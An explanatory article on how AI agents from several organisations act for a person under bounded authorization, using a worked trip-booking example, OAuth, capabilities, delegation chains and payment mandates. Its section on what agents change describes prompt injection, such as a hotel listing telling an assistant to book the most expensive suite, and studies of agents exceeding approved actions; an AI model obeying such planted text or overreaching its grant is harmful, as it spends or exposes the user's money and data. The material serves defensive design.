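# Federated networks of AI agents acting for people under bounded authorization

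## What is a federated network of agents acting under bounded grants?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses actions, such as searching, booking, paying or sending messages, and carries them out in other systems. Agents from several organisations form a federated network acting under bounded grants when they work on one person's errand and each holds only the authority the errand requires. The network is federated because no single organisation runs all of it, so each has to decide whether to accept authority that someone else granted. The grants are bounded because each limits what an agent may do, with which data or money, and for how long.

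*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in online, defines an agent as an AI system that acts on outside services based on decisions its model makes while running. A chatbot that only produces text does not meet this definition.

### Mara's trip

Mara lets her assistant book a work trip for 10–12 March 2027. It may spend at most €900 in total, see only when she is free or busy, and pass authority on through at most two further agents. Her permission expires at 18:00 on 18 December 2026. The assistant cannot issue a plane ticket or reserve a room itself, so it uses an airline's flight agent and an online marketplace's hotel agent, and Mara's bank pays. Four different organisations run the assistant, the flight agent, the hotel agent and the bank, and Mara may never have dealt with the marketplace before.

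Mara is the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose authority an agent exercises. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word more broadly for any entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and some recent writers count agents and even tools as principals. In the narrower sense used here, the assistant is not a principal.

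The authority she gives for the task is a grant. An instruction such as "book my trip" states a goal, and software cannot check a payment against a goal. It can check the payment against a structured statement of the grant's limits, such as permitted operations, recipients and times, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls an authorization envelope.

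The grant then has to reach the systems that will act on it. Suppose the assistant wants to look at Mara's calendar. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to a person's account in another, the request runs as follows:

1. The assistant asks an authorization server, the service that issues credentials for the calendar, for access to free and busy times.
2. Mara signs in there and approves the request.
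3. The authorization server issues a token, a digital credential (usually signed) that carries the grant or refers to it.
4. The assistant presents the token to the resource server, the service that holds the calendar. The bank is a resource server too, since the term also covers services that perform an action.
5. A decision point compares the request with the grant, and an enforcement point lets it through or blocks it.

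If the assistant asks whether Mara is free on 10 March, it gets an answer. If it asks for the titles of her meetings, the decision point returns a refusal and the enforcement point withholds the data. An organisation can have one of these components without the other. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, says a common source of failure is assuming that a system with policy rules in its configuration will enforce them in all circumstances. If nothing enforces the rules, an agent can do whatever it is technically able to do.

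Each of these organisations also has a trust domain, a set of systems under one administration that accept the same issuers of identity and authority. For example, the bank's payment system accepts tokens from the bank's own authorization server, but the airline's booking system would not normally accept them unless the airline had agreed to.

### Who is acting, and in whose name

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. The flight agent might prove that it belongs to the airline and still have no right to take €600 from Mara's account. South points out that an agent's request involves two identities. The service has to know which software is calling, and someone has to confirm that the user is who she claims to be and meant to grant these particular permissions.

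An agent can also use another party's authority in two ways, impersonation and delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes them by what the receiving service can see. When the assistant impersonates Mara, the bank receives a token that identifies Mara and, as far as it can tell, is dealing with her. When Mara delegates to the assistant, the assistant keeps its own identity and the bank knows that it is acting for her. A delegation token typically names both parties. An impersonation token can still be narrow or short-lived, so impersonation does not necessarily give the agent more power than delegation.

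*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft for the same foundation, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a personal secret code. A member who gives her code to a friend cannot later shut the friend out without changing her own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came on a given night. The report counts an arrangement as delegation only if the owner can revoke the other party's access without changing her own and the service can attribute each use to the person who made it. This test is stricter than the one in the OAuth standard, which depends only on identity. South reports that agents' actions often cannot be distinguished from their users', so many agents would fail both tests.

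### The confused deputy

Even when delegation uses clear identities, a program can still misuse authority it legitimately holds. The standard case comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in the file (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output, and one user learned the billing file's name and supplied it. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing.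 The operating system found the license and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, and it could not indicate which one a given request relied on.

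The compiler could not refuse to write into SYSX, because some users had good reason to put output there, and banning the name (SYSX)BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose explicitly between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. To send debugging output to a file, a user hands the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without a capability for the billing records cannot name them as a destination.

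The marketplace's hotel agent could end up in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the marketplace lets it charge any customer's stored card. An assistant working for a stranger books a room and gives Mara's customer number for payment. If the hotel agent passes the number along, the payment system receives a request from an agent authorized to charge her card, and Mara pays for the stranger's room.

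### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial recur throughout the work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In one of the tutorial's examples, a human airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, but only a boarding agent can print a flight's passenger list.

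Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes shortcuts such as reusing saved approvals suspect, because the system has to update them when the authority changes.

The operating system checked the request that destroyed Tymshare's billing records, so mediation was in place but did not prevent the loss. The compiler's license covered a whole directory, though it needed only one file there. A narrower license would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. Hardy noted that any solution must prevent that too.

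### What agents change

A conventional program follows steps that a developer has already fixed, so an administrator can work out beforehand which permissions it needs. This is harder for an agent, which chooses its steps as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission for one route doesn't necessarily cover the other.

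This makes least privilege hard to apply, because the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on choices the agent has not made yet. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to pay bills the day before they fall due. The agent needs the power to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky venture. Asking the user to approve each new permission avoids this until the user starts clicking OK without reading.

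Agents also read text written by strangers, and a language model has no firm boundary between material to work on and instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a hotel listing might include an instruction to book the most expensive suite, and an assistant that reads it might comply. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. On this view, developers can cure the classical confused deputy but can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the harm it does. The argument rests on the fact that these models predict the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. If it is right, capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. They would stop a stranger from naming Mara's account, but the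 assistant already holds a valid capability for that account, and the listing can still lead it to overspend.

The third change is that agents recruit other agents, some of which exist only for seconds. Each step can lose some context. For example, an assistant may summarise the task for a second agent, which then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Surapani and colleagues describe the result as an action that passes authentication but is no longer connected to what the user authorized. Complete mediation therefore requires checking authorization at every service where the work has an effect, not only at the first request.

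### Federation, distribution and federated learning

Federation here means that separately run trust domains accept one another's statements about identity and authority under agreed rules. The boundaries between domains are administrative and do not depend on where the software runs. Mara's bank might spread its systems over data centres in three countries and still be one trust domain, with one set of administrators and one list of accepted issuers. The flight agent and the hotel agent might run on the same rented machine and belong to two different domains. Howell (2000), in a doctoral dissertation on sharing across administrative boundaries, objected that conventional systems build an organisation's hierarchy into their mechanisms, which then hinder anyone who needs to share with an outsider. Agents face the same obstacle. South writes that current OAuth frameworks work well for agents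 inside a single trust domain but may fall short when the work crosses domains.

Federated learning is a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices or servers. It shares only the word "federated" with these agent networks and has no bearing on who may authorize a payment.

### Seven properties of sharing

A delegation scheme is good if it meets people's needs, and Marc Stiegler, a researcher at HP Labs, drew his criteria for one from ordinary life. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) retells a story his colleague Alan Karp used to illustrate the idea. In an emergency, Stiegler asked Karp to park his car in Karp's garage. Karp couldn't, so he asked a neighbour to do it and to get the garage key from Karp's son. This seems normal, but it would seem absurd if the car were a computer file and the key were access to Karp's account, even though the structure is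 almost the same. Stiegler's criteria are the features that the physical version has and the online version lacks.

| Property | Requirement | In Mara's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | People can share without undue delay | The assistant can bring in a hotel agent that it found a minute ago |
| Attenuated | A holder can share part of a permission | The hotel agent gets a portion of the €900 |
| Chained | A recipient can share onward | The hotel agent can call on another agent, within Mara's limit |
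| Composable | One request can draw on permissions from several sources | A booking combines Mara's permission to pay with the marketplace's permission to reserve rooms |
| Revocable | A delegator can withdraw what it shared | Mara can cancel the hotel booking authority and leave the flight alone |
| Accountable | Each delegator can assign a responsible party | If the hotel agent books two rooms, the trail leads to the marketplace |
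| Cross-organisation | Sharing works between organisations that do not trust each other | The bank can honour a request that began with another company's assistant |

Stiegler named six. In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) added a seventh, revocation, because he said Stiegler had forgotten it. Other participants replied that the six already covered it, since withdrawing authority is just narrowing it to nothing. Chris Hibbert disagreed because in several systems he had used, narrowing a permission was trivial but making it revocable took extra work. That seems reason enough to test for revocation separately.

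The access control list, which records who may open a file, does badly by these criteria. Bucci and colleagues describe Alice, who has put Bob on the list for one of her files. If Bob wants to share the file with Carol, he has to ask Alice. When Alice is away, he has to wait, and he may well give Carol his password instead. If Alice does add Carol, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. If Carol then misuses the file, Alice, who doesn't know Carol, has no record of who vouched for her.

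## What does an authorization envelope contain, and how is it drawn from what a person wants?

Mara set five limits, but a bank's software could not use them to decide whether to pay a particular hotel, because she named no sellers and did not say how many bookings she wanted. Her assistant has to propose the missing limits, and she has to approve them. The full envelope might look like this.

| Field | Mara's envelope | Who supplied it |
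|---|---|---|
| Operations | Search for travel, book it and pay for it; read the calendar | Assistant |
| Resources | A return flight and a hotel room for 10–12 March 2027; free and busy times only; one bank account | Mara, except the choice of account |
| Recipients | Payments to the airline and the marketplace only | Assistant |
| Amounts | €900 in total | Mara |
| Number of calls | One flight booking and one hotel booking; any number of searches | Assistant |
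| Time window | From her approval until 18:00 on 18 December 2026 | Mara |
| Purpose | Work travel | Mara |
| Delegation depth | At most two further agents in any chain | Mara |
| Fresh approval | Any change to a booking already made | Assistant |

### What goes wrong without each field

Without a list of operations, permission to use a tool covers everything the tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file tool for which one standing permission covers both listing and deleting files. Mara's calendar tool might likewise be able to delete her meetings. Without a list of resources, the permission also covers all the data available to the tool. When a user lets an agent review one public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the permission may extend to every repository the tool can reach.

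If the envelope names no recipients, an assistant that has read a malicious hotel listing can pay a reasonable amount to the wrong company.

A spending limit can apply to each payment or to all of them together. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) describes an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each, but no more than $50,000 in a week. If Mara's €900 limit applied to each payment, the assistant could spend €900 on the flight and another €900 on the hotel.

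A limit on the number of bookings guards against duplicate bookings that fit within the budget. Suppose the confirmation for a €150 room never arrives and the assistant tries again. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the first booking had gone through, Mara would have two rooms and could still be under her €900 budget.

The time window is separate from the dates of the trip. Without the December deadline, the assistant could still buy a flight in February, after Mara had made other plans. The deadline also needs a time zone, since the airline's servers may be in another one.

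Purpose is the hardest field to enforce, because a bank can't tell from a payment request whether a hotel stay is for work. Without a purpose field, though, an agent can use authority Mara gave it for one part of her life in another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving an assistant different credentials for work and for personal use, which reduces purpose to a label that software can compare. A service could then refuse to let the assistant fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

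Delegation depth counts the agents along one chain. The flight agent and the hotel agent are each one step from the assistant, so each may bring in one more agent. Without this field, the hotel agent's helper could recruit helpers of its own, and there would be no limit on how many organisations could act in Mara's name.

The last field lets an envelope stay narrow without failing when something unexpected happens. South and colleagues propose that anything a policy neither allows nor forbids should go to the user for a decision. If the assistant can't ask, it must either stop when the hotel changes her room or have wider authority from the start.

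Developers also have to agree on what an absent field means. If one company's software treats a missing list of recipients as "nobody" and another's treats it as "anybody", the same envelope grants different permissions in each.

### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth usually expresses a grant as scopes, which are short strings whose meaning each service defines. An email service might offer one scope for reading mail and another for sending it. Suppose Mara approves "send email" so that the assistant can tell a hotel she will arrive late. The resulting token lets the assistant send any message to anyone until the token expires, because the string has no field for the recipient, attachments or number of messages.

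Consent dialogs in agent software often let one approval cover more than the action the agent asked to take. Li and colleagues describe an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user clicks "Always Allow", the agent can then send any file to any address. Their system, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and offers choices that name both the files and the recipients. A later attempt to send a different file to a different address prompts the user again.

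Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how much detail broad scopes lose. Three people labelled 120 agent tools by what each could do, such as spending, sending or deleting. Yan assigned each tool a broad read, write or admin scope and expanded the scope into the actions it would cover. These actions matched the human labels for 16.7% of the tools, while a language model that read the tools' descriptions matched them for 72.5%. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so broad scopes may do better on ordinary ones.

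*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), an internet standard also known as RFC 9396, lets an application send a structured description of what it wants to do. For the flight, Mara's assistant could send her bank this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "travel_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "identifier": "mara-current-account",
    "payee": "Example Air",
    "currency": "EUR",
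    "max_amount": "600.00",
    "max_payments": 1
  }
]
```

The standard requires a type and defines a few common fields, including the actions and the identifier, here Mara's account. The bank defines the remaining fields for payments of this type. Its authorization server shows Mara the request in readable form and, if she agrees, issues a token with these limits. The server must reject any unknown type and any field outside the type's definition, so it can't silently drop an unrecognized limit.

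Each service still decides what its own fields mean, so two banks might differ on whether a booking fee counts toward the maximum amount. Madhira notes that the more expressive authorization frameworks generally lack a shared method for evaluating such limits.

### From a sentence to a policy

Few people will write JSON to book a hotel. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the policy from ordinary language. They distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. Software can enforce limits on resources more reliably, because it can list resources, whereas a task such as "draft a financial report" is open-ended. They therefore rely on structured resource limits for security and use plain language as a convenient way to write them. One of their examples runs as follows:

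1. A user writes that the agent may read and change the directories for "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A model turns this into a policy that lists the project's directories and explicitly denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

The limits can then go into a delegation token, which the user signs. This token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent, which the user has registered with an identity provider. A service that trusts the provider can check all three tokens before it grants access. South and colleagues leave to future work how reliably a model does the translation in step 2.

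The review in step 3 is also demanding for the user. Surapani and colleagues point out that a policy has to be simple enough for a non-expert to check and precise enough for software to enforce. They list three possible approaches. A system can show a readable version of the policy for the user to narrow or reject, or offer ready-made envelopes for common errands. Researchers could also develop a formal mapping from sentences to policies and prove that it preserves meaning. So far, none of these comes with guarantees.

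Ready-made envelopes would probably suit business trips better than personal data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which Wu and colleagues asked 203 people what they would let a future assistant share with which apps. Answers varied widely between people, and the same person might share a location with one app but not another.

A model can also draft a bad policy because of something it has read. If the assistant has already opened a hotel listing that contains a prompt injection, the injection could influence the policy's limits as well as the booking. Conseca, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, therefore derives policies only from context that someone has marked as trusted. For Mara, this might include her request and her employer's travel rules but no hotel listings. Trusted material informs the policy but doesn't grant permission by itself. For example, a company directory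 can supply the travel office's address without authorising the assistant to send anything there.

Other systems fit permissions to a plan. If Mara's assistant plans to check her calendar, buy a flight and reserve a room, a system called MiniScope selects only permissions that cover those steps. PAuth instead derives permissions from parts of the written request, and according to Surapani and colleagues, these are narrower than the permissions granted through ordinary OAuth consent. Permissions fitted to a plan can't be narrower than the plan. If the assistant decides to search Mara's email for her frequent-flyer number, the plan requires access to her email, even though she could have typed the number herself. If the flight then sells out and the assistant changes its plan, it needs new permissions.

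### How often the translation is right

Most tests of translation start from written access rules, which already state who may do what. A request like "Book my trip" leaves much more for the model to fill in, so models probably do worse on errands like Mara's than on these tests.

Even when rules are already written down, the main difficulty is interpreting and validating them rather than writing the code, according to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which translates such rules into Rego, a language for access policies. Its pipeline splits each rule into parts, checks the parts against a schema, and then compiles and tests the result. Compiling exposes broken code, but a policy that has lost one of its limits can still compile and grant too much access.

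Back-translation can catch a lost limit: software turns the finished policy back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this check found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 when a model from a different family judged the comparison. The errors it missed had lost a condition or named the wrong object while staying close to the original wording. Mara's instructions could lose a condition in the same way. If "read my calendar, free and busy times only" became "read my calendar", it would still look like something she asked for. Conditions can also be lost after a correct translation. The enforcement software in that study did not check them, so it left conditional permissions to the application.

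Accuracy is hard to measure without reference policies to compare against. *AutoCedar* (2026), which presents a system that writes policies in another language, Cedar, found none in the existing collections of written rules. It built 200 cases by writing a formal specification first and having a language model restate it as an organisation's requirement. Text produced this way is likely to be clearer than what people type in a hurry.

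A policy also has to match the tools an agent uses. A rule against deleting things only works if the software can identify which tools delete. Yan tested a language model on 100 tools it had not seen, and its full set of action labels matched people's for 69% of them. In a simulation over all 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed blocks to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concluded that the model was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

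Li and colleagues report better results for ConLeash, which checks the details of each call as well as the tool's name. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Neither study tested tools designed to deceive the checker.

### Consent fatigue

All these methods involve asking the user questions at some point, and people who face many of them start approving without reading, a problem called consent fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. In that paper's survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

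A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work and were shown a plainly dangerous command in place of a normal request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The refusal rate also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and low stakes don't obviously explain that decline.

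Prompts can also be too obscure to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One routine-looking prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, but approving it allowed any code hidden in the script to run.

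Approving limits in advance ought to help, since the user answers fewer questions and can give each one more thought. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans simply because the plans are bad, so this is weak evidence that people think harder about permissions when they see the whole task.

Yan compared the approaches with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

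| | Approve each action | Model screens actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The advance rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was ready to act. They then said yes more often than people in the other groups. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules. The gap between advance rules and approving each action remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between advance rules and the model's screening did not. The study can't show why people who had set rules were more willing to approve.

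It also doesn't settle whether an envelope like Mara's would do better. Yan's spending rule had no amounts, sellers or list of purchases, so it covered both a ride the user had asked for and $12 of travel insurance the user hadn't asked for. Mara's envelope covers only one flight and one hotel room, so it excludes the insurance. People may also be more willing to commit to narrow limits. In a trial by Li and colleagues, the 16 participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when those permissions had specific boundaries as when they covered a whole tool. The trial was small, and a preference for narrow permissions doesn't prove that they prevent harm.

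### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by agents. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and the current version is 0.2. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* comes with sample programs, but it is less clear how much anyone uses the protocol with real money. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent buying a cup of coffee in a live purchase that ran on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard system.

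AP2's envelopes are signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular items and goes to the seller. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money, so Mara's bank can learn the payee and the amount without seeing what she bought. Either kind can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished order, or open, meaning it sets limits for an order that does not exist yet.

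The protocol assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a possible attacker. Mara therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. Suppose she is at her desk when the assistant finds a return flight for €420. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this the "human present" mode, and the purchase goes like this:

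1. The airline signs a description of the order, including the price.
2. The assistant drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to Mara. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and it signs both.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the bank, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
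5. The assistant gives the airline the token and the checkout mandate. The airline compares the mandate with the current order, its payment processor checks the payment mandate, and each returns a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the airline's signed order that changes if anyone alters the order. So the assistant can't use Mara's approval for a €420 flight to buy one for €700.

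Now suppose Mara wants the assistant to watch for a cheaper fare while she sleeps. Beforehand, she signs open mandates that contain her limits, an expiry time and the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key. When a suitable fare appears, the assistant signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with Mara's open ones. The airline checks the order against her limits on sellers and items, and the bank checks the payment against her limits on amounts and payees. If the airline isn't sure that the order meets her wishes, it can require her to come back and confirm it.

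Some of Mara's envelope fits these mandates easily. AP2 has fields for the maximum amount, the permitted payees, the number of payments and the expiry time. The trip is harder to specify, because an open checkout mandate lists acceptable items by product identifier, so the assistant would have to know the exact flights before Mara signed. Version 0.2 has no built-in way to express "any flight that arrives on 10 March", though developers can define new kinds of limit.

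The €900 total is also hard to express in AP2. An order must satisfy the whole item list, and the flight and the room come from different sellers, so they need separate pairs of mandates. AP2 has a budget field that keeps a running total, but it applies to repeated use of one payment mandate, and each open payment mandate must refer to a particular checkout mandate. Mara would probably have to divide the money beforehand, for example €600 for the flight and €300 for the hotel. If the flight then cost €420, the assistant could not put the remaining €180 toward a better room.

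Even the units are ambiguous. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but the example beside that definition is 100.50, and a longer example writes $200 as 20000. If two programs followed different examples, one could read the other's €600 limit as €6 or €60,000.

AP2 does not cover Mara's calendar, so the assistant needs a separate grant for that. The current specification also does not cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Because Mara's open mandates name the assistant's key, another agent could not use them even if the assistant sent it a copy.

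## How can an agent pass on part of its authority without enlarging it?

Mara allows her assistant to bring in other agents. To give the flight agent some of its authority, the assistant needs to issue a new grant that covers only the flight, and the bank must be able to confirm that this grant stays within the one Mara approved. The assistant can't just pass on a copy of its own token, because the copy would either carry the full €900 and access to Mara's calendar or, like AP2's open mandates, work only with the assistant's key.

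An agent can pass on part of its authority online or offline. Online, it asks an authorization server to issue a narrower grant. Offline, it makes the narrower grant itself, and the bank checks the grant on arrival. Most designs specifically for agents are still Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops OAuth and many other internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews it.

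### When is one grant no broader than another?

The grant an agent holds is the parent, and the grant it passes on is the child. The child is no broader than the parent if the parent allows every action the child allows. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, writes this as C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C is the set of combinations of a tool and its arguments that a token permits.

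Software can't list all these combinations, because even one payment tool accepts a vast number of amounts and payees. Instead, the software compares the two grants one field at a time.

| Field | The child is no broader if | What the assistant gives the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | They are a subset of the parent's | Book and pay for a flight |
| Resources | They are a subset of the parent's | A return flight for 10–12 March and the bank account, but not the calendar |
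| Recipients | They are a subset of the parent's | The airline |
| Amount | It is no greater | €500 |
| Number of bookings | It is no greater | One flight |
| Expiry | It is no later | 18:00 on 15 December 2026 |
| Remaining depth | It is smaller by at least one | One further agent |
| Fresh approval | The child requires it wherever the parent does | Any change to the booking |

Every condition has to hold, so the assistant can't give the flight agent less money to make up for a later deadline. Some grants can't be ranked by breadth. For example, €500 for flights is neither broader nor narrower than €300 for hotels, so an agent that holds one can't turn it into the other.

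A missing limit counts as no limit, so if the parent names the airline as the only payee and the child has no list of payees, the child is broader than the parent. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), another draft, states this rule and adds that a child may raise a minimum but not lower it. If a parent requires at least two years' tenure, for example, a child may require three but not one.

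The original grant and the one passed on can also express limits in different forms. A fixed payment of €450 fits within "up to €500", and one named seller fits within a list that includes it. "Any seller except this one" doesn't fit within a list of two approved sellers, because it allows sellers who aren't on the list. Niyikiza's draft has a rule for each permitted pair of forms and requires software to reject all other pairs. This will sometimes block a harmless grant, but it also blocks unanticipated pairs.

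The relation is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one link to the next. Call the assistant's grant G₀, the flight agent's G₁ and the booking agent's G₂, and write ≤ for "no broader than":

G₂ ≤ G₁ and G₁ ≤ G₀ together imply G₂ ≤ G₀.

This follows field by field. If every operation in G₂ is in G₁ and every operation in G₁ is in G₀, then every operation in G₂ is in G₀. The same reasoning covers amounts (€450 is no more than €500, which is no more than €900), expiry times and depth. A bank that checks each link therefore knows that the last grant falls within Mara's, however many agents stand between them. The bank has to check every link because, if an agent enlarged its grant at an unchecked one, every later grant could be narrower than the enlarged grant and still exceed what that agent had received.

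### The booking agent's €450

Suppose the flight agent can search for fares but needs a separate booking agent to issue the ticket. The grants would look like this:

| Holder | Depth | Further agents allowed | Amount | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | 2 | €900 | 18 December, 18:00 |
| Flight agent | 1 | 1 | €500 | 15 December, 18:00 |
| Booking agent | 2 | 0 | €450 | 15 December, 12:00 |

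The bank accepts this chain. Suppose the flight agent gives the booking agent €700 instead. A bank that compared the last grant only with the first would accept the new chain, because €700 is still less than Mara's €900. A bank that checks every link rejects it, because the flight agent had only €500 to give.

The bank has to check the grant itself because it can't know what software the flight agent runs, and a compromised agent can write any number. A well-built flight agent would never create the €700 grant. Asor defines attenuation as taking the tighter value in every field of the parent and the request, so a request for €700 against a €500 parent produces a €500 grant.

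The booking agent is at depth two and can't delegate further, because any grant it made would be at depth three, which is over the limit. The limit applies only to grants, so another company's agent could still choose the ticket while the booking agent sends the payment request, and the bank would see nothing unusual. Niyikiza also warns against setting the limit too low, because agents that can't pass on a narrower token are under pressure to share their own broader one.

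Niyikiza and Asor both store the limit on delegation depth in a field named `del_max_depth`, but Niyikiza counts the steps after the first token and Asor counts the tokens. The same limit for Mara is therefore 2 in Niyikiza's draft and 3 in Asor's. If a bank read an Asor token by Niyikiza's rule, it would let in a third agent.

Passing on part of a grant doesn't reduce the original. After authorizing the flight agent to spend €500, the assistant still holds a valid grant for €900 and could authorize a hotel agent to spend €500 too. Each new grant is within the €900 limit, but together they allow €1,000 of spending. Checking each one separately against the original can't detect this.

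### The online method

The online method is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), the standard by Jones and colleagues. To bring in the booking agent, the flight agent could use it as follows:

1. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which carries the authority it holds for Mara's errand, and an actor token, which identifies the booking agent.
2. It asks for a new token limited to €450.
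3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the request.
4. If so, the server signs a new token for the booking agent.

The new token can record who took part, in a field called `act`, short for actor. Each earlier actor sits inside the one that came after it:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "flight-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
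    }
  }
}
```

This record identifies the agents but not how much authority each one had. Under the standard, the receiving service should base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, here the booking agent. The names nested further in are only for information. If the server mistakenly issued the booking agent a token for €700 instead of €450, the bank would receive a valid signature and the same accurate list of agents, so it could not detect the error from the list.

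Counting the names doesn't reliably enforce Mara's limit on further agents either, because an agent that exchanges a token twice can appear twice in the record. The standard doesn't specify whether the server should remove the duplicate. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft that would make the field more uniform, leaves the rules on whether an actor may act for someone to each deployment.

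*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second field, `delegation_chain`, to supply what `act` leaves out. The field holds one record for each delegation. Each record gives the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and it can include the permissions passed on. The authorization server must sign every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation and the agent can't later deny a real one.

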